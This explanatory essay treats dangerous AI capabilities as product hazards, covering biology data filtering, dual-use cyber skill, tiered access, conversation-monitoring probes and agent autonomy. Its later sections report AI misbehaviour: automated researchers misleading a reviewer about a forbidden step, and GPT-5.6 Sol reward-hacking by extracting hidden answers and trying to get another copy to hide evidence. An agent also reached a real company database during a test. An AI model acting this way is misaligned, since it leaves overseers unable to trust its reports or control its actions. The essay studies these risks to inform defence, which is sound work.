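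Filtering appears to work better for some hazards than for others. When other researchers removed toxic language from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is that insulting somebody takes no precise knowledge, while virology consists of particular facts found in relatively few documents.

### Models trained on genomes

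Some biology models learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out that anyone can download and modify Evo 2, and they see limits to what filtering can achieve in such models.

The viral genomes missing from Evo 2's training data are easy to describe and often easy to find, which makes the exclusion easier to undo. Scientific databases publish the genomes of many viruses, so someone who wants to restore the missing data needs less judgment to choose it than someone assembling papers on weapons. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to a narrow group of users, since it would presumably be weaker at helping develop a vaccine against one of the excluded viruses.

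### How much of the danger is knowledge?

A hazard score from WMDP measures how well a model answers questions, but doesn't measure what a person could do with the answers. Growing a virus, for example, also takes steady hands, sterile technique and the ability to see when something has gone wrong.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps with that work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

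Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three tasks in the core sequence were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks model the creation of a virus from its genetic code.

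Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded in either group that the result can't show that AI made things worse or rule out a real benefit.

Other measures favored AI slightly. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis planned afterwards that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a small hindrance, to 2.6 times.

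The comparison with the internet group is the one that matters for filtering, because removing knowledge from a model can take away only what the model adds to a person's other sources. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 added little for beginners. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and filtering a language model does not affect access to it.

The result may not last, since the trial tested models that companies have since replaced. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model might not make these mistakes. If later models do help more, filtering will have more to remove. A trained biologist might also gain more than these beginners did, because a missing fact is more likely to hold up someone who already has the manual skills.

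In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that biosecurity researchers used to distinguish two dangers. Language models would make existing knowledge accessible to novices, and specialized biology models would let experts do things they couldn't do before. The paper argues that coding agents complicate this distinction, because an agent that writes software could help someone modify a biology model or build a new one. A developer can filter virology out of such an agent's training data, but the skill that would be dangerous here is programming, which its customers pay for.

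## Cyber skill: finding flaws to repair them or to exploit them

An agent that can write software can also search it for mistakes. Security specialists call a mistake a vulnerability if it lets an outsider do something like read private data or take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of it. Writing either one requires finding the vulnerability first, so an AI developer can't take this skill away from intruders without also taking it away from the engineers who try to keep them out. Cyber skill is probably the clearest case of a product hazard among the abilities of current AI models.

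### The steps that both sides need

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it announced in April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where there might be a mistake, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then judged whether the vulnerability was real and important enough to pursue.

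Nearly all of this work would help either side.

| Step | Needed to repair? | Needed to exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and work out what it does | Yes | Yes |
| Find a vulnerability | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that it is real | Yes | Yes |
| Judge how much damage it could do | Yes | Yes |
| Write a patch and test it | Yes | No |
| Write a working exploit | Sometimes, as proof | Yes |
| Break into a network and move through it | Only in authorized tests | Yes |

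Defenders sometimes need the last two steps too, so removing just those would make a model less useful for defense. A team with a thousand reports of possible vulnerabilities has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit shows that a vulnerability is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at writing exploits. Two companies that tried the model, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that it could combine several minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack, which helped them see which minor ones to fix. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their networks, which is much the same work as a real intrusion except that the owner has given permission.

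Writing patches is the one step that only defenders need. But even a patch can help attackers for a while, because it draws attention to a vulnerability that many users have not yet patched. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could also turn such vulnerabilities into exploits.

### Where the skill came from

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. This is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check it against the training data. If it is right, a developer that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at breaking into systems, even without intending to.

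The change was sudden. Only a month before, Anthropic had described an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser, which Mozilla then patched. When Anthropic asked it to write exploits for these vulnerabilities, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

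So for a short time, defenders had a model that could find vulnerabilities but could seldom exploit them. This gap reflected the stage models had reached, not a design choice, and it did not carry over to Mythos Preview.

AI also makes this skill available to people who lack it. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model can produce the whole exploit because an exploit is software, whereas in the laboratory trial with beginners, AI could give advice but the participants still had to handle the cells.

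The search is also inexpensive. The researchers spent less than $20,000 to run the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems. OpenBSD's developers have since patched that vulnerability, but an attacker with the same model could have run the same search for the same price.

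### The 32-step network

Writing an exploit is only part of an attack, since an intruder usually has to move between machines before reaching anything valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

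In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a simulated attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the entire attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed to complete that simulation.

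Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the May version is, but the improvement is consistent with the institute's other measurements. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The institute does not know whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

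The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and nothing happens when the model does something that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but can't say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, though, so an attacker with more money might get further.

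### Opus 4.7, a model with less cyber skill by design

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. If this worked, it would be a rare case of a company removing part of a product hazard from a commercial model. But the announcement does not describe the method or the size of any reduction.

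Ordinary coding ability does not seem to have declined. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that the score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 percent. Cyber skill stayed at about the level of Opus 4.6, according to the commentator thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

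That is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had held back cyber skill without much weakening the model's other abilities, but also if the general improvements in Opus 4.7 happened not to help much with cyber tasks. To tell which explanation is right, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction. It has published no such comparison, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the hazard the reduction removed.

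Opus 4.7 retained a good deal of cyber skill, however much Anthropic removed. It reached a real company's database during one of Irregular's misconfigured tests. Its successor, Opus 4.8, was somewhat better at most cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it without safeguards, though still substantially behind Mythos Preview.

### What happened when Anthropic withheld cyber training

A simpler approach is not to train a model on cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic took this approach with Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two models' test results with those of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests.

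| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open-source targets in which the model found a vulnerability | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Complete exploits for Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for the part of Chrome that runs web page code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

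Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5 but is worse at exploiting them. If Opus 5 were a modified version of Mythos 5, the change would have removed 69 percent of the complete exploits for open-source targets, 41 percent for Firefox and 25 percent for Chrome, but less than 1 percent of the ability to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, so the change would also have preserved most of the model's usefulness elsewhere.

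This is the best public evidence that the two skills can be separated in a strong model. But Anthropic did not make Opus 5 by removing something from Mythos 5, and the two models may differ for many reasons. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. Yet Mythos Preview became very good at such tasks even though Anthropic says it did not explicitly train that model for them. So a lack of cyber training can't fully explain the gap, unless Mythos 5 received training that Mythos Preview did not.

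The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less encouraging. Anthropic withheld cyber training from both models, but the number of complete Chrome exploits still rose from 2 to 99. Withholding the training may slow the growth of the skill, but general progress has more than offset any slowing.

The UK institute also tested an early version of Opus 5 and found no such gap between it and the Mythos models. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security. No model has finished a newer simulation with basic defenses. Opus 5 got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, though it completed fewer steps on average.

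The institute builds its simulated networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder there probably has little need for original exploits, so a model that is worse at writing them is at little disadvantage. Opus 5 is clearly less dangerous than Mythos 5 to a well-maintained browser, but the two seem about equally dangerous to a small firm that hasn't updated its software in years.

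### How good are the models at repair?

To measure how far attack and defense can be separated, researchers would need to score repair as carefully as they score attack, but so far they mostly haven't. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and only one focuses explicitly on defense. In that benchmark, the model reads threat reports and writes rules for detecting the threats, so it doesn't test whether a model can patch a vulnerability.

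Endor Labs, a software security company, does test this with a benchmark in which an agent must fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking anything. Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June, scored 59.8 percent on keeping the software working but only 19.0 percent on security. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that AI models alone are not enough, and Fable 5's safeguards may have interfered with some of the tasks. Still, the result suggests that a model can be excellent at attack and mediocre at repair, which is the worst combination for defenders.

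Repair is slow for human reasons as well. In April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in their programs. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, Anthropic pays security professionals to check the most serious reports before it sends them on. An attacker needs to exploit only one vulnerability and doesn't have to wait for anyone.

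Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and they did. Today defenders use them routinely, and large projects run them continuously on important open-source software. The comparison is reasonable for finding vulnerabilities, but fuzzers don't write exploits or use them to break into networks, so defenders may fare worse with models that do.

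### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since Anthropic could not or did not remove the skill from its strongest models, it limited who could use them. It first gave Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026) and some open-source developers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says one of the main reasons was the model's skill at exploits, including its ability to combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before similar models became widely available. A source told Axios that OpenAI also planned to release a comparable model only to a small set of companies, through the Trusted Access for Cyber program.

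In June, Anthropic went further and sold one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is available to the public and has stricter safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answers instead.

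This approach, called tiered access, gives different users different versions of a model or different safeguards on the same one. It does not remove the hazard. Fable 5 is as capable of writing exploits as Mythos 5, and CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that without safeguards people could misuse it "to cause serious damage".

Engineers would call these safeguards active. Anthropic says that in Opus 5, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe detects signs of a cyberattack, it alerts a second model, which examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. Either one can miss an attack or block honest work.

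### Source code and finished programs

A developer can disrupt honest users less by blocking less. Fable 5's safeguards treat searching for vulnerabilities as dangerous in itself, but Opus 5 lets anyone search for them in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks searching in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the finished program. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85 percent fewer interventions than with Fable 5.

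The rule is sensible, but it separates attackers from defenders imperfectly. OpenBSD is open source, so an attacker can read its code as easily as its developers can. The rule can also block defenders. A hospital that wants to check a program it bought may have only the compiled version, which it cannot use Opus 5 to check with an ordinary account.

Even so, blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code might have protected very little. Epoch AI argues that models were already good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. The security startup AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

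However, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, although some of the increase may reflect more searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. If attackers can already find vulnerabilities with other tools, a ban on searching would mostly hurt defenders. Restricting exploits makes more sense, since Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend there, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

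### Checking who is asking

Some defenders need the blocked abilities too. Anthropic launched a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals along with Opus 4.7. Members can have blocks lifted for work such as looking for vulnerabilities for rewards, and business customers can apply for permission to do penetration testing.

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024) explains why a better refusal rule can't replace checking users. The same question about a vulnerability may come from a researcher or a criminal, and both can give the same innocent reason for asking. Any rule will therefore block some honest users and let some attackers through. Irregular recommends a range of responses between answering freely and refusing. A developer can answer but watch what the user does next, or answer only after checking who the user is.

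Irregular suggests stricter checks for more advanced requests. Basic techniques are in textbooks, so refusing to explain them protects little. Fewer people need expert techniques, and most of those people work for known organizations that can vouch for them. A request to exploit a vulnerability that became public yesterday also deserves more care than one about a vulnerability that most people patched years ago.

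*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) turns this idea into a more formal scheme. The system sorts each answer the model is about to give into a risk category, such as advanced cybersecurity or advanced biology, then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday questions need no credentials, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from all users. For the categories in between, a user would need an email address from a recognized organization and confirmation from somebody authorized to speak for it. An outside company that already verifies identities would check these, and the developer would log what verified users do.

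The scheme depends on recognizing risky answers reliably. A separate monitoring model may miss some because it is often smaller than the model it monitors. Wybitul proposes building the detector into the model itself, with a method like the one Shilov and colleagues used to concentrate biology knowledge in a removable part. During training, a small module would learn the risky subject. Whenever the model needed that module to answer a question, the system would pause and check the user's credentials.

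Wybitul presents this detector as a theoretical idea and has not built it. It may be especially hard to apply to cybersecurity. Facts about a virus can sit in one module because few other tasks need them, but a model looking for a vulnerability uses general programming knowledge. If that knowledge stays outside the module, the model may be able to do much of the search without triggering the check, but moving it inside means that ordinary programming will trigger the check constantly.

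Governments have tried something similar with chemicals, as in the proposed US rule that only registered buyers could get ammonium nitrate. An AI developer that runs the model on its own computers has more control than a fertilizer dealer, because it can see every request and cut off a user at once, while the dealer can't track the fertilizer after delivery. But misuse of a model can spread more easily, because one dishonest customer can use it to write an exploit and pass copies to any number of people, whereas a bomber needs a large quantity of fertilizer and uses it up.

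### Defenders left out and attackers let in

Tiered access burdens a small group of users, mostly the ones it is supposed to help. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5 at launch, so some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model. An article on longform.social describes one user's early tests, which are weak evidence that the safeguards pick out cybersecurity requests in general, with little regard to whether they are harmful. Safeguards that worked this way would turn away defenders as readily as attackers.

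A company with a security department can pass verification by proving what it does, but a student or a volunteer who maintains a popular program at home may have no organization to vouch for them. Volunteers matter to everyone's security because companies build their products on software that volunteers maintain. Wybitul acknowledges unequal access as a drawback, along with the loss of privacy and the friction of false alarms.

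Verification also has trouble keeping attackers out. It can confirm that a person works at a security company, but not what that person intends to do or whether somebody has stolen the account. Irregular's answer is to grant access provisionally and have staff review how each customer uses it. This should catch careless abuse, but it is less likely to catch a patient employee whose requests look like ordinary penetration testing. Such testing is legitimate only with the network owner's permission, which the model's developer may have no way to confirm.

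### When someone else has the model

Theft of the model's weights would bypass all of these safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a thief who copied the weights of the public version would also have the restricted one. The probe and the second model that monitor conversations work only if the operator leaves them on. A thief would switch them off and could then make as many copies of the model as the available computers allowed.

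Removing the skill of writing exploits would give more protection here than restricting access to it. If a developer could cut the skill out of the public model, as GRAM deleted modules from small models, anyone who stole that model would have to train it further to restore the skill. Tiered access leaves the skill in the model, so its protection depends on how well the company guards its computers.

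Other developers can also build a similar model without stealing anything. In April, the UK institute expected more models with Mythos Preview's abilities to follow. By late July, less than four months after deciding that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly, Anthropic had put Opus 5 on general sale with safeguards. The institute had judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Restricting access can give defenders time to repair their software, but in this case it gave them little.

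## Autonomy and the unwanted tendencies that come with it

An agent that breaks into a real company during a test must have the ability to work through many steps without help and the disposition to keep going where a careful person would stop. Reports of such incidents tend to mix the two, but customers pay only for the ability. A firm that gives an agent a large programming job wants it to work alone, but gains nothing if it tends to cheat on tests, exceed its instructions or misreport what it did. At first sight, these dispositions resemble the dioxin in the herbicide 2,4,5-T, an impurity that did nothing to kill weeds.

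### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how well an agent can work alone by the length of the tasks it can finish. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

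METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one.

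METR (2026) estimated in January that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is more than 270 times as long, or about eight doublings in three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace had picked up in 2024.

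The comparison is rough because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, between the two estimates, and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The people it times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the code might be much quicker.

Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Running an agent again does not always fix a failure. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

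### Longer jobs and fewer checks

If an agent can manage only five-minute tasks, its user has to divide a large job into small pieces and check each one, which may take longer than doing the job without the agent. If the agent can manage a two-day job, the user can hand over all of it and check only the result. This saves labor because nobody watches the steps in between, but that is also why a mistake or an unauthorized action can go unnoticed until the end.

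The ability to work on a task for a long time also helps an agent carry out long harmful projects. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour could neither rebuild a large program nor complete the UK institute's 32-step network attack.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested mainly what the model could do, because it thinks current models' limited capability does more than their good behavior to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. It expects good behavior to matter more as capability grows. Customers are paying developers to make models more capable, which removes the protection that limited capability provides.

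An agent's time horizon measures how much it could do alone. The company using the agent decides how much to let it do, and can check it every ten minutes however long its time horizon is. Frequent checks give up some of the savings, so autonomy is a product hazard that the company can reduce by accepting a less useful product.

### Proposals to do without autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as a user gives an agent more control. They would rule out systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, because these offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

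A coding agent that works inside a sandbox would probably count as semi-autonomous, so the proposal could leave many current products on the market. But the proposal depends on constraints holding, and those on OpenAI's agents failed in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A developer may believe its system is semi-autonomous and later discover that it is not.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to avoid agency altogether in very powerful systems. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would form theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it in their research, and developers could use it to judge whether an agent's planned action was dangerous. It could also help people design more advanced AI, a job that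 Bengio and colleagues consider especially risky to give to agents.

Keeping such a system from becoming an agent takes some care, because its answers can change the world. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, might start one. If training rewarded the system whenever its forecasts came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. They would also limit the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast. The paper is a research plan and does not report tests of a finished system.

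### Gwern's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tool AIs from agent AIs. Both work out which action would be best. A tool, such as Google Maps, displays the answer and leaves the decision to the user, while an agent takes the action itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against Karnofsky that people will not stick with tools.

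Part of Gwern's case is economic. If a person's decisions take up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and may eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the human players at first helped a good deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake.

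The other part concerns intelligence. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn more than one that passively receives data. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first learned to predict moves in human games but became better than any human only after playing against itself. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it never has to be worse than a tool.

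There are replies to both parts. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, and cites a 2019 report in which the researcher Eric Drexler argued that narrow tools would prevail economically despite the benefits of agency. Today's language models get much of their intelligence from predicting a fixed collection of text. A large model that only predicts could do most of the reasoning, and smaller agents could query it when they needed to act.

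So far the market has favored agents, as Gwern predicted. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model pushed agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. The argument about intelligence is harder to settle because developers combine both methods, first training a model to predict text and then training it on tasks where it has to act or reason to reach a result.

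The reply about prediction also exposes a weakness in the case for non-agentic AI. If a model that only answers questions can do most of the reasoning an agent needs, someone can turn it into an agent with a little ordinary software that repeatedly prompts the model for what a skilled programmer would do next and carries out the answer. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although its developer had trained it only to predict text. Leaving agency out of a model may remove much of the hazard, but that protection would not last long once other people had the weights. A developer that kept the model on its own computers could watch for such use.

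How much usefulness is lost depends on the job. A chemist who wants to know which of ten compounds to test first might find a Scientist AI just as useful as an agent, but a firm that wants its website repaired overnight would find a Scientist AI nearly useless.

### Bad dispositions as impurities

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, then a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends on passing a set of tests, a model that finds the answer key scores as well as one that writes a correct program, and training reinforces both behaviors. Finding the answer key is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task.

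Reward hacking is thus a by-product, like the dioxin. Customers don't want it, since a program that passes its tests only because the agent rewrote them is still broken. If a developer could train away reward hacking without changing anything else, it would be an impurity hazard, and the developer would have no reason to keep it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to train away ten kinds of bad behavior, with AI doing most of the work. For each behavior, they set up five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one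 another's scores before trying again, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closed. For a single test, this is the share of hazard removed if every point short of perfect counts as hazard. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 40 percent on another would score 60 percent, and a method that failed to improve the result on even one test would score zero.

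| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has privately judged false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
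| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures come from the tests on which the agents were trying to improve results, and each is the best of about 150 attempts on average, so luck has inflated them somewhat. But the improvement carried over to a test the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times as large. It also mostly held up in audits where another AI invented new scenarios and talked to the model over several turns.

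### What the fixes cost

Anthropic, where Chen and his coauthors did the work, says the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows some declines. The researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematical word problems, and following precise instructions, for example about format. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

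Each of these drops is small enough to be chance, and the researchers' check was loose. A method failed only if the new score was clearly below the old one, which with 200 questions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that the model is as capable as before. If the training had no effect on following instructions, a drop in all ten cases would be about as surprising as ten tails in a row. The cases are not independent, since they share five starting models and the same questions, but a real decline still seems more likely than chance.

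The reward-hacking fix closed nearly the whole gap, but the model's score on math problems fell by 10 points, which may be partly chance. If the drop is real, reward hacking was slightly harder to remove than the 96 percent figure suggests.

Fixing one failure can also make another worse. So when the researchers moved on to a commercial model, they had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any fix that significantly worsened one. Here the agent was Claude Sonnet 5, which chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model than itself. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap in simulated audits, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because the audits covered only the ten failures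 it was working on, while Anthropic's training had to deal with others as well.

It is unknown whether the fixes last. Chen and colleagues did not test them against extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that rewards cheating in the first place. A developer that applied the fixes and then trained the model to be a better programmer might have to apply them again.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated too, and a monitor caught them doing so in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating.

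Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry about research where no test can settle whether a fix works. Human reviewers would then have to judge it, and the errors that survived would tend to be those reviewers are worst at noticing. Copies of one model might also make the same mistake, so agreement between them would prove little. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures with good tests, so their success is weak evidence about a disposition that nobody has thought to measure.

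### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more reward hacking than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the secret tests would check.

METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and shorter than Mythos Preview's.

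| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly, and discarding such runs left no data for several of the longest tasks. So a bad disposition can make it harder to measure the ability it comes with. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

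Besides cheating, Sol also concealed misbehavior, according to METR, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Reward hacking would be more dangerous if learning to cheat on tests made a model dishonest in general. METR's report shows that cheating and concealment occurred in the same model, but not that one led to the other.

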